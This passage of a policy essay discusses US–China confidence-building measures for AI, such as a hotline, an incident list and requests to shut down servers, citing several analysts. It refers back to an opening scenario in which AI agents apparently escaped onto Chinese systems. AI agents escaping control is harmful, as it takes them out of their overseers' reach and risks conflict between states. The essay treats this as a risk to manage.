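Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September summit's limited results may be close to the most that US–China relations allow. He argues that the United States leads in AI but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates talks on cooperation. Chan also doubts that a larger bargain is likely. The Straits Times quotes him calling an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

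War on the Rocks presents the case for small confidence-building measures. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline after the Cuban missile crisis even though they did not trust each other, and American leaders used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. Such measures are voluntary, either side can abandon them, and officials can come to treat the talks as an end in themselves. But a government that knows how its rival normally behaves in a crisis can notice sooner when something is wrong.

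McGuire partly agrees, since he also thinks dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build confidence. His estimate is plausible for inspections, shared logs and promises to shut down servers on request. It seems too pessimistic for a named contact and a list of incidents that warrant a call, which require very little of either side and do not affect who is ahead.

Even a call alone would help in the opening case. If Washington called before Chinese technicians found the agents, Beijing would have some reason to think the escape was an accident, because attackers seldom announce themselves. A clever attacker might also call, so the call would be only modest evidence, but it might persuade Beijing to investigate before retaliating.

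Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic goal is a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. The two governments could start with the Hugging Face attack, which is already public, and go through what each would have told the other and when. They could also call each other unannounced on a Sunday and time how long it takes to reach someone who can have a server switched off.
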